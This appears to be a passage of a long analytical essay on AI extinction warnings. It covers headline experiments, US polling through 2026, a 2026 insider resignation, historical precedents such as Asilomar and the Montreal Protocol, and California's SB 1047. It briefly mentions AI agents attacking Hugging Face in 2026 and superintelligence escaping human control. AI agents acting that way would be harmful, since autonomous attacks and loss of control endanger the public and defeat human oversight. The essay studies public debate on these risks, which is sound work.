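| Limits of language models | Whether they learn to act reliably in unfamiliar situations | How much to spend on preparing before anyone knows |
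| Drive to dominate | Whether agents with ordinary tasks seek control that nobody asked for | How small a chance of disaster is small enough |
| Present harms | Whether talk of extinction reduces action on them | How to weigh certain harm to some against possible harm to all |
| Commercial motives | Who lobbies for which rules, and whom the rules hurt | Whether more safety is worth having fewer competitors |
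| Normal technology | How fast people adopt AI, and whether defences keep up | Who should have access to the most capable models |

Bengio noticed the second of these in 2019, when he suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem of machines' goals, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. People can disagree in this way even when they agree on the probability. In his 2023 essay Bengio recalled a similar difference between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over the nuclear chain reaction. Fermi put the chance at 10 percent and thought it was cautious to play that down, which suits a scientist deciding what to assert. Szilard thought it was cautious to assume the reaction would work and take every precaution, an approach that suits someone deciding what to do.

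Delay also harms particular people. Bengio would accept finding a cure for cancer a bit later in return for more safety, but someone who has cancer now could reasonably object, even if she shared all his beliefs about AI.

Remedies can also work against each other. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that publishing models widely helps people defend themselves and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but could release a superintelligence that nobody can control. Restricting access has the opposite effects, so they don't expect a compromise to work. Governments that are unsure do have one reason to favour restriction, which is that they can allow publication a year later but can't take back weights that people have already copied. This reason holds only if the companies that benefit from the restriction haven't become powerful enough to keep it in place.

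## What expert warnings do to public opinion

Some signatories of the 2023 call for a pause wanted to get the public's attention. One of them, James Koppel, said in an interview for *Why They're Worried* (2023) that he would do a lot to "convince one person to take AI risks more seriously". But most people never read the arguments between Hinton, Russell and their critics, and see only a headline, perhaps with a famous name in it. Researchers can measure a headline's effect by showing it to a randomly chosen group and comparing that group's answers with those of people who didn't see it, a comparison that polls can't make.

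### Experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, while Hinton and Russell were giving their warnings.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening sentences, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality.

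Reading headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. The rise was 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was only 0.31 and was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four would be expected to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

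The experiments also tested whether the same headlines distract people from present harms by lowering concern about them. In the first experiment, the headlines slightly raised that concern. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the *impact* of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance after correction. The third and largest experiment did not show this drop. The paper's title therefore claims slightly more than its evidence supports, but any distraction was too weak or too inconsistent to show up reliably. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe. Gilardi concluded that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

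Oddly, participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they came about, as roughly equal to that of present harms. Anyone who took extinction literally should have rated it far above a harm like biased software. Perhaps people give a high number to anything serious, or perhaps they weren't picturing everyone dying. Either way, their ratings are a poor guide to what they would give up to prevent extinction.

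The published results of these experiments cover what people believed soon after reading. Evidence on whether warnings make people act comes partly from campaigners. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that try to engage the public on AI, argue that stories of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the end of humanity to their own lives. They also say concern rises more when a message is about losing work, relationships or mental health. That may be good advice for a campaign, but it doesn't help Hinton, who thinks a takeover is the worst of the dangers and wants people to believe that in particular.

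### Who gives the warning, and how many experts agree

Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the warning but not the person giving it, so their results can't show how much a Nobel Prize adds to a warning's effect. Field gave some participants a text by Russell, but his four texts differed in their arguments as well as their authors, and his participants were experts.

The effect of a warning may also depend on its audience. In a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people new to the subject tended to raise their estimates of the risk after the talk, while the self-described experts who changed theirs all lowered them. The survey had no control group, and everyone had chosen to attend.

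A cleaner test would give everyone the same warning and change only the speaker's name, or the share of experts said to agree. Climate researchers have studied the effect of stating expert agreement for years. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists had concluded that people are causing climate change. Participants' estimates of that agreement rose from about 67 percent to about 80 percent. Their own belief in climate change, worry about it and support for action rose much less.

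In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues repeated the test with 10,527 people. The message again corrected people's estimates of the agreement. It slightly raised belief in climate change and worry about it, but had no direct effect on support for public action. Some participants also read that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, which is closer to what Hinton and Russell say about AI. Adding this statement made no further difference.

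AI experts' warnings probably affect public opinion even less, mainly because the experts are divided. Nobody can truthfully tell the public that 97 percent of them agree about extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, many researchers put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 percent or more, but most thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones. Readers who saw only one of these findings would probably form different impressions depending on which one they saw. Dissent also seems to matter a lot. Aklin and Urpelainen, in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), found that even a small minority of sceptical scientists could reduce Americans' support for such policy. If the same holds for AI, journalists who quote LeCun alongside Hinton may cancel much of Hinton's effect.

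Americans had underestimated how far climate scientists agree, so learning the correct figure pushed them towards concern. With AI, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that American voters already thought large-scale harms likelier than experts did. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) also found that experts saw less risk in AI than the public did. Accurately reporting what the typical expert thinks could therefore make people less worried. Hinton and Russell are not typical experts, and the effect of their warnings depends partly on whether audiences know that.

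### Whether advocacy costs a scientist credibility

Hinton and Russell describe the dangers of AI and also ask for laws, and many scientists fear that asking for laws makes the public trust them less. Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). Each of 1,235 Americans read a short biography of an invented climate scientist and one of six posts attributed to him. The mildest post reported a finding. Three others described the risks, set out the arguments for and against policies, or called for action in general terms. The last two asked for specific policies, one for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants and the other for more nuclear power stations.

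Only the call for nuclear power lowered his credibility. The call for limits on carbon dioxide was just as specific, so the loss apparently came from that particular policy rather than from advocacy itself. Trust in climate scientists as a group was the same whichever post people read.

Taking sides in an election seems to damage trust in experts more. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Zhang told some Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Donald Trump's supporters who were told this trusted the journal much less and were less likely to choose its articles about the pandemic. The endorsement barely changed anyone's view of the candidates.

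By this standard, Russell risks little by asking for safety requirements. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. A ban on superintelligence might divide people more. The comparison is limited because Kotcher's scientist was a stranger who wrote a single post and had no stake in the energy business. People who warn about AI have often built it or own shares in it, and listeners may question their motives before considering the policy.

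### What the polls recorded

If warnings reach enough people, their effect might appear in polls that repeat the same question. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the longest series, in which the Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Gallup (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good. The polling company YouGov asks about AI causing the end of the human race. Its 2023 figure comes from a poll discussed in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, its 2024 figure from New Humanist, and both 2025 figures from YouGov (2025).

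| American adults who are or say | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Concerned that AI could end the human race | – | 46% | 39% | 37% in March, 43% in June | – |

General concern rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, the period of the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction. New Humanist reports that the share of people in Britain who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 to 17 percent over the same period. The timing doesn't show whether the warnings caused these increases, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 also appeared in those months and could have made people uneasy on their own. The warnings were themselves a response to these products.

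Concern did not rise steadily in 2024 either, though Hinton won the Nobel Prize and both men were in the news repeatedly. Pew's figure stayed flat, and concern about extinction was lower than in 2023. Poll figures also barely differed before and after the December 2024 BBC interview in which Hinton gave his 10 to 20 percent estimate. Just before the interview, 36 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The following March, YouGov's figure was 37 percent.

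The interview may still have had an effect. If a news story makes 7 in every 100 of its readers newly concerned, and a fifth of all adults read it, the share of adults who are concerned rises by 1.4 percentage points. A poll of 1,100 people has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of nearly 6. A single warning could therefore have the full effect the experiments suggest without the polls detecting it. Repeated warnings might also keep concern from fading, in which case polls would show no change.

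Other explanations fit the trends at least as well. Worry about jobs may be one. Pew found that 71 percent of Americans in 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024. Concern among adults under 30 fell slightly between 2023 and 2024 and then climbed from 39 to 55 percent, while among people over 65 it didn't rise. It is hard to see why warnings about extinction would raise concern among the young but not among older people. Using AI may also raise concern. In an earlier poll, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Concern could therefore rise as more people use AI, even without any warnings, unless the link exists because worried people are more curious about AI.

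The share of people who fear extinction also depends heavily on the question asked. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that 47.9 percent of Americans in 2023 agreed that AI "is likely to cause human extinction". SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent told YouGov and Yahoo News in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Yet only 27 percent of 3,008 voters polled in May and June 2026 thought extinction from AI likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Because the questions differed, these figures don't show that fear rose and then fell. Some people will also call almost any disaster likely if a pollster mentions it. In the YouGov poll that compared AI users with non-users, a quarter of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that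 an alien invasion would wipe out humanity.

Jain's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues, and 6 percent named AI. While 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, 25 percent thought so and did not name AI as a top issue. So roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction named AI, hardly more than among voters in general. The others may think the danger is distant or that politicians can't do anything about it, or they may not believe what they told the pollster in the same way they believe that rents are high.

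### The alarm of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 or 9 September 2026 (accounts differ), after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. One person may view a post many times, but few statements about AI have spread so far.

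Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed him. He said he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

Hinton had been giving much the same figure for two years. The number itself explains little of the difference in reaction. If the risk is equal every year, Hubinger's 10 percent over 10 years comes to about 1 percent a year. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, over the 30 years that the *Guardian* attached to it, comes to between 0.35 and 0.74 percent. Hubinger's annual figure is therefore up to three times as high, a gap most readers would not have worked out. But a decade sounds much closer than three, and most adults expect to be alive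 at the end of it.

The position of the speakers probably mattered more. Hinton had also left a large AI company, but he said that it had acted very responsibly. Coxon accused his employers, and Hubinger, who still worked for one of them, agreed with him. People tend to believe a statement when the speaker could suffer for making it. Americans also had little faith in the companies already. At the end of that month, 74 percent told Quinnipiac that they had not much trust, or none, in the leaders of AI companies, so an insider's accusation confirmed what they suspected. Hinton had mostly given journalists a probability to report, whereas this story had a resignation and a culprit.

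The audience had also changed. AI had become far more capable since 2024, and AI agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. In May, 71 percent of Americans already thought AI was developing too fast, according to YouGov (2026). Axios reported that many were unhappy about jobs, power bills and data centres before the debate turned to extinction.

The public may hear a probability differently from the researchers who state it. According to Axios, 10 percent can be shorthand inside a laboratory for great uncertainty about something that has never happened. Outside, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The public's interpretation is partly justified, because Hubinger said he meant it, and a person who is deeply uncertain whether a product will kill everyone still has a reason to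 stop and check. But the aircraft comparison, like Hinton's comparison with a bus, makes a guess sound like an engineer's calculation.

All these explanations fit, and nobody can rerun the week without one of them to see which mattered. An experiment could test at least the first few by giving readers the same 10 percent estimate from a professor, a current employee and a former employee.

### Whether the warnings were marketing

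Axios reports that some people thought Hubinger's post was a terrible blunder, while others saw it as calculated "fear marketing" weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. The reasoning behind the second view is that a product that might end the world must be very powerful, which would make investors willing to pay for it.

The timing gives Anthropic a motive, but the theory doesn't explain Coxon well, since he had left and publicly said that his former employer was behaving irresponsibly. It also doesn't easily explain why Hubinger admitted that there was no plan, which invites regulators and lawsuits and is awkward news before a sale of shares. A blunder seems more likely than a plot, though what Hubinger wrote may have been neither, just a frank answer from someone used to talking to colleagues. Even proof that the post had raised the share price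 would not settle why he wrote it, because a company can benefit from a warning that its author sincerely believes.

### What changed afterwards

Alarming polls followed within days. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported on a poll by *Politico*. The Yahoo News poll had already found a majority eleven months earlier, though the "now" in Landymore's title suggests a change. Quinnipiac's headline figure, 73 percent concerned that AI could threaten human survival, can't show a change either, because there is no earlier reading for comparison.

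Quinnipiac did repeat one question, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The answers hardly changed between March and late September, when 53 percent expected more harm. Because the question is about daily life, people could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answers. Still, the largest burst of publicity the extinction risk has ever had did not noticeably change this broader judgement of AI.

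Americans wanted caution, but most did not want a halt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, while 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference. Quinnipiac also asked people to choose which danger concerned them more. Even after two weeks of headlines about AI agents acting on their own, 33 percent chose that danger, while 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm.

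The warnings may have drawn more attention to AI without changing opinions of it as much. Senators soon held a briefing on the subject, which suggests this. Repeating Jain's question about voters' most important issues would test the idea better than another poll on whether AI might kill everyone.

Over the longer period, the clearest change is a widening gap between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. YouGov may have conducted the 2026 poll before Coxon resigned, but there was a clear partisan gap afterwards too. In late September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious,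 according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Conservatives had three years of the same warnings from the same scientists, so if the warnings raised concern among liberals, something else must explain why they did so only among liberals, perhaps distrust of technology companies close to a Republican president.

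## When earlier scientists' warnings changed policy

Scientists have sometimes changed policy without first winning over the public. Hinton discussed two precedents in a telephone interview with the Nobel Prize website about his award on 8 October 2024. He said everybody knows that the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon, and the question is whether politicians and companies are willing to do it. With AI, he said, people have "much less idea" of what will happen or what to do about it. The interviewer then asked about Asilomar, the 1975 conference where biologists agreed on rules for their own genetic experiments. Hinton called it "a good model to look at", but he expected AI to be much harder because it has many more practical uses.

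The atomic bomb and the ozone layer are two further comparisons. In all four cases, it matters whether the scientists agreed, whether they controlled the dangerous activity, whether anyone could already see harm, whether a cheap substitute existed, and who would bear the cost of acting.

### The atomic scientists of 1945

Leo Szilard, whose idea of a chain reaction Russell uses to argue for early preparation, spent the summer of 1945 trying to limit the use of the bomb that came from it. On 11 June he and six colleagues at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, addressed a secret report to the War Department. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned that a nuclear arms race would start "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb, and that other countries might overcome America's lead in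 three or four years. The group wanted the government to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, as the Allies called themselves, in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. Governments could then control the new weapons together, for example by rationing uranium ore.

Officials rejected this within ten days. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, a committee under Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had already discussed a demonstration on 31 May. Its members feared that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. Their scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, supported them on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945).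 The advisers reported that scientists' opinions were "not unanimous" and that they themselves saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Stimson's committee agreed on 21 June.

Szilard tried again on 17 July with 69 co-signers. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed peace terms and refused to surrender. He no longer asked for a demonstration. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held the petition until August, and it never reached Stimson or Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

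Groves also had the Chicago scientists polled. Only 15 percent wanted the military to use the bomb in the most effective way, while 46 percent wanted a military demonstration in Japan and another chance for it to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*. Somebody then summarised the result as 87 percent in favour of some military use, a total that includes people who wanted a demonstration in the United States first. With opinion this divided, officials could find scientists to support almost any decision.

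The Chicago group's forecast was good. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Nobody could check the forecast in 1945, but Stimson's committee also thought America would soon lose its monopoly, and the two groups mainly disagreed about what to do in the meantime.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes an issue advocate, who argues for one policy, from an honest broker, who sets out the options and their likely consequences so that officials can choose. By this definition, Szilard was an advocate. Oppenheimer's panel looked more neutral, and told the government that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems, but it also backed a single option. Franck and colleagues came closer to brokering in one passage. They wrote that the government should reveal the bomb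 in a demonstration if international control seemed achievable, but that otherwise even a demonstration might be a mistake, because secrecy would delay the arms race and could lengthen America's lead.

Pielke accepts that scientists may be advocates, but he objects when they present advocacy as neutral advice, because officials then can't tell which parts rest on expertise. The petition had no effect, but by that test it was more straightforward than the panel's reply.

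The same scientists were much more successful after Hiroshima. Congress was considering a bill that could have left the military in control of atomic research. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts how scientists from the Manhattan Project opened a Washington office with one secretary and won the support of farmers', women's and labour organisations. Truman withdrew his support for the bill. On 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, he signed a different bill that put civilians in charge. The scientists got less openness than they wanted, because the new law kept atomic information secret even from Britain.

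Since the petition, the bomb had stopped being a secret, so its makers could speak to the public, and everyone had seen what it did. Civilian control was also a modest request, which mainly took some authority from the army. International control required much more of governments, and they did not agree on it. In June 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over atomic energy, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and inspections afterwards. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the plan had failed by early 1947.

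### Asilomar and the biologists

The biologists had an advantage over Szilard because they did the dangerous work themselves and could stop. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms and growing the result in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus or for a toxin could escape. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to suspend certain experiments, and in February 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to resume them.

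Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels of precaution, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat, drink or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. A few experiments had to wait, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous organisms or grew more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make harmful products.

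The biologists also had something close to an easy substitute. They could breed bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, which Berg and colleagues expected to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Researchers could therefore do nearly the same science at much less risk.

The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of this research, turned the scheme into rules in June 1976, about two years after the call for a pause. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grant. Congress considered several bills but passed none. Berg and colleagues had said the dangers might prove smaller than they feared, and the institutes began to relax the rules in 1978, after further research suggested the risks were lower. The *Science* paper that Hinton and Russell co-wrote in 2024 also proposed rules that would tighten or relax automatically as evidence came in.

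Asilomar is a better example of scientists restraining themselves than of scientists persuading a government, because the government mostly adopted what they had agreed. It also supports Hinton's reason for expecting restraint to be harder with AI. Berg and colleagues noted that there had "as yet been no practical application" of the technique. Herbert Boyer and Robert Swanson founded Genentech, the first company built on it, in April 1976, when the rules were almost ready. Researchers lost some months of work to the pause, but hardly anyone lost a product or a profit. When the 2023 call for a pause in AI was published, ChatGPT already had many millions of users, and few of the signatories could stop a training run.

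### Ozone, and Haas on networks of experts

In June 1974, a month before the biologists asked for their pause, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

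Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom from a CFC destroys a molecule of ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, and a second reaction then frees the atom to destroy another. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them.

The United States banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans in March 1978, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Other uses continued, and the market for CFCs grew again in the 1980s. A timeline from the University at Albany shows that countries signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. In September 1987, 13 years after the warning, the United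 States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their production of certain CFCs by 1998. Later amendments moved the date for a complete phase-out up to 1996.

Governments acted to protect the ozone layer before the science was settled. The US National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. Researchers had also not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Michael McElroy, a Harvard chemist, told Congress only in October 1987, a month after the Montreal Protocol was signed, that there was no longer reason to doubt it.

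The political scientist Peter Haas gives the experts much of the credit for the treaty. His *Introduction* (1992) describes an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Officials turn to such a network when they can't interpret a problem themselves, and its members may gain lasting influence by taking government posts. Haas adds that this influence is limited because powerful states can still refuse to act.

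Officials found the science of ozone depletion hard to interpret. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas notes that at least 192 chemical reactions take place in the stratosphere. Changing the assumed growth in CFC emissions from 1.2 to 2.5 percent a year increased the projected harm to health by 90 percent. Few ministers could judge such models without help. Haas argues that the experts had the most effect by influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because other governments and companies then had to respond to those two.

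Other scholars give more weight to the companies. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, points out that ozone depletion had a largely technological solution, which gave companies a central role. CFC makers announced new substitutes around the time of the Montreal Protocol, according to The Conversation's *What are ozone depleting substances*. Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, finds that neither the experts' consensus nor a chemical company's search for profit is a sufficient explanation.

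DuPont's behaviour supports Grundmann. In March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. OpenMind reports that he told the Senate the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. That same month a panel of scientists announced ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere. Three weeks after its refusal, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The new measurements probably explain why DuPont changed its position when it did, and it could afford to do so because of the substitutes.

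The United States acted on CFCs in spray cans within four years of the 1974 warning. Manufacturers could easily use other propellants or a pump in those products. It took fourteen years to limit production for refrigeration and other uses that were harder to replace. The cost of switching can explain that difference, but expert agreement can't, because the chemistry and the scientists were the same for every use.

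### Hansen, and Kingdon on brief openings

James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified about climate change nine months after the Montreal Protocol. On 23 June 1988, during a heatwave and a severe drought, he told a Senate committee he was 99 percent confident that the recent warming was a real trend. He said the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. Most climate scientists expected carbon dioxide to warm the planet, but many thought Hansen was too quick to say scientists had detected that warming.

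Hansen did not ask the senators for a particular law, but a conference in Toronto the following week called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Governments created a scientific panel on climate change in 1988 and signed a general treaty in 1992. In 1997, nine years after the testimony, industrial countries agreed in Kyoto to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 percent. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that did not also bind developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly two thirds between 1988 and 2023.

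John Kingdon, another political scientist, explains why a warning that gets a lot of attention can lead to little action. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argues that a proposal is likely to pass when officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable solution ready, and political conditions favour it. These conditions coincide only briefly, so the people who succeed have usually prepared their proposal in advance. In 1988 the heat made senators notice the problem, and Senator Timothy Wirth, who had organised the hearing, introduced a bill that summer. But a large cut in emissions would have raised costs for nearly everyone who used energy, and his bill never passed. The atomic scientists had all three conditions in 1946, when the public was paying attention, their allies had written a bill, and few people outside the army stood to lose from it.

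Kingdon's account is easier to apply afterwards than beforehand, because one can always explain a bill's passage by saying the opening was real and its failure by saying political conditions were wrong. It is still useful to people who give warnings, because it implies they should have a proposal ready before the public starts to worry.

The climate case also complicates Hinton's comparison. People knew in 1988 that burning less carbon would slow the warming, but nobody knew how to replace it in a modern economy at a price voters would accept, when solar panels cost dozens of times what they do now. Only part of the remedy was known, and the same is true of AI. Companies could avoid the danger of superintelligence by not building it, as Russell and others demanded in a 2025 letter, but nobody knows how to get the benefits without the danger.

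### The AI warnings against the same questions

| Case | Did the experts agree? | Did they control the activity? | Could people see harm? | Was there a cheap substitute? | Who would bear the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the bomb, 1945 | No | No | Not yet | No | The army, and soldiers if the war lasted longer |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes, weakened bacteria | Researchers |
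| Ozone, 1974–1987 | On the chemistry, less on the scale | No | From 1985 | For spray cans early, for other uses later | Makers and users of CFCs |
| Climate, 1988 | On future warming, less on whether it had begun | No | Disputed | No | Nearly everyone who used energy |
| AI, 2024 | No | Only those inside the companies | Misuse and errors, but no takeover | No | AI companies, investors and users |

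Four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because several conditions differ from one case to the next. The cases are also famous, unlike many warnings that governments ignored or that proved false. Comparisons within a case are better evidence, because the scientists and the danger stay the same. The atomic scientists' success in 1946 and the early ban on spray cans suggest that a warning is most effective when it comes with a request that requires little sacrifice.

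By that standard, the 2024 warnings were poorly placed to change policy. Hinton's request for more safety research was fairly cheap to meet, but Russell's proposal to require proof of safety before release would have stopped the sale of every leading language model, and nobody had a safer product that could do the same work.

The ozone case gives some reason for hope, because companies put more effort into substitutes once they expected limits on CFCs. Russell's proposal is meant to work in a similar way, since a company that can't sell a system without proving it safe has a reason to pay for research into systems that can be proven safe. But DuPont needed only another gas that would cool a refrigerator. Customers want AI systems that can plan and act, and that same ability worries Hinton and Russell, so a substitute without it would be worth much less to customers.

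AI resembles the ozone case more closely in its small number of producers. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a government has few firms to persuade or regulate. This advantage disappears once a company publishes a model's weights. Franck and colleagues faced an easier problem with uranium, since inspectors can keep track of ore. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, which Russell wants manufacturers to fit with locks. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI, observes that many plans for controlling nuclear energy began by stating that it had a dual nature. The same is true of chips, which can train a medical model or a dangerous one.

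The researchers who gave the AI warnings had much less control over the work they warned about than the biologists at Asilomar. Hinton had left Google, and Russell worked at a university. Employees of AI companies could refuse to work on a model, but their employers could replace them. These employees also risked their careers, as Szilard's co-signers had. Few of the co-signers could continue in weapons work after the war, and many could not get security clearance, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. *A Right to Warn*, which AI company employees published in 2024, asked for protection against this kind of retaliation.

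AI researchers as a whole also don't form an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because they disagree about what could cause a catastrophe and how likely it is. Hinton, Russell and their 23 co-authors on the *Science* paper come closer. They share an aim and many beliefs about causes, but their field has no agreed standard for deciding whether a system is dangerous. The ozone researchers could measure ozone, and their critics had to accept the readings. AI researchers all accepted that agents had attacked Hugging Face in 2026, but still disagreed about what the attack meant.

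Under Pielke's distinction, Russell was clearly an advocate, since he openly argued for particular rules. Hinton is harder to place because he said in 2024 that he was "just preaching the problem", which is not advocacy of one policy, but he also didn't set out a range of options as an honest broker would. On Kingdon's account, doing neither was a weakness, because legislators who share Hinton's fear still need a bill to vote for.

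## The California AI safety bill of 2024

On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in the California legislature. Hinton and Russell both supported it publicly. Most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in the state and all of them do business there, so the law would have reached far beyond California. One of the bill's three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

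### What the bill required

The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that adapted such a model also had to comply if it spent more than $10 million on at least 3 × 10^25 further operations. Legislative staff had written in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the bill targeted models so advanced "that they are not yet known to exist".

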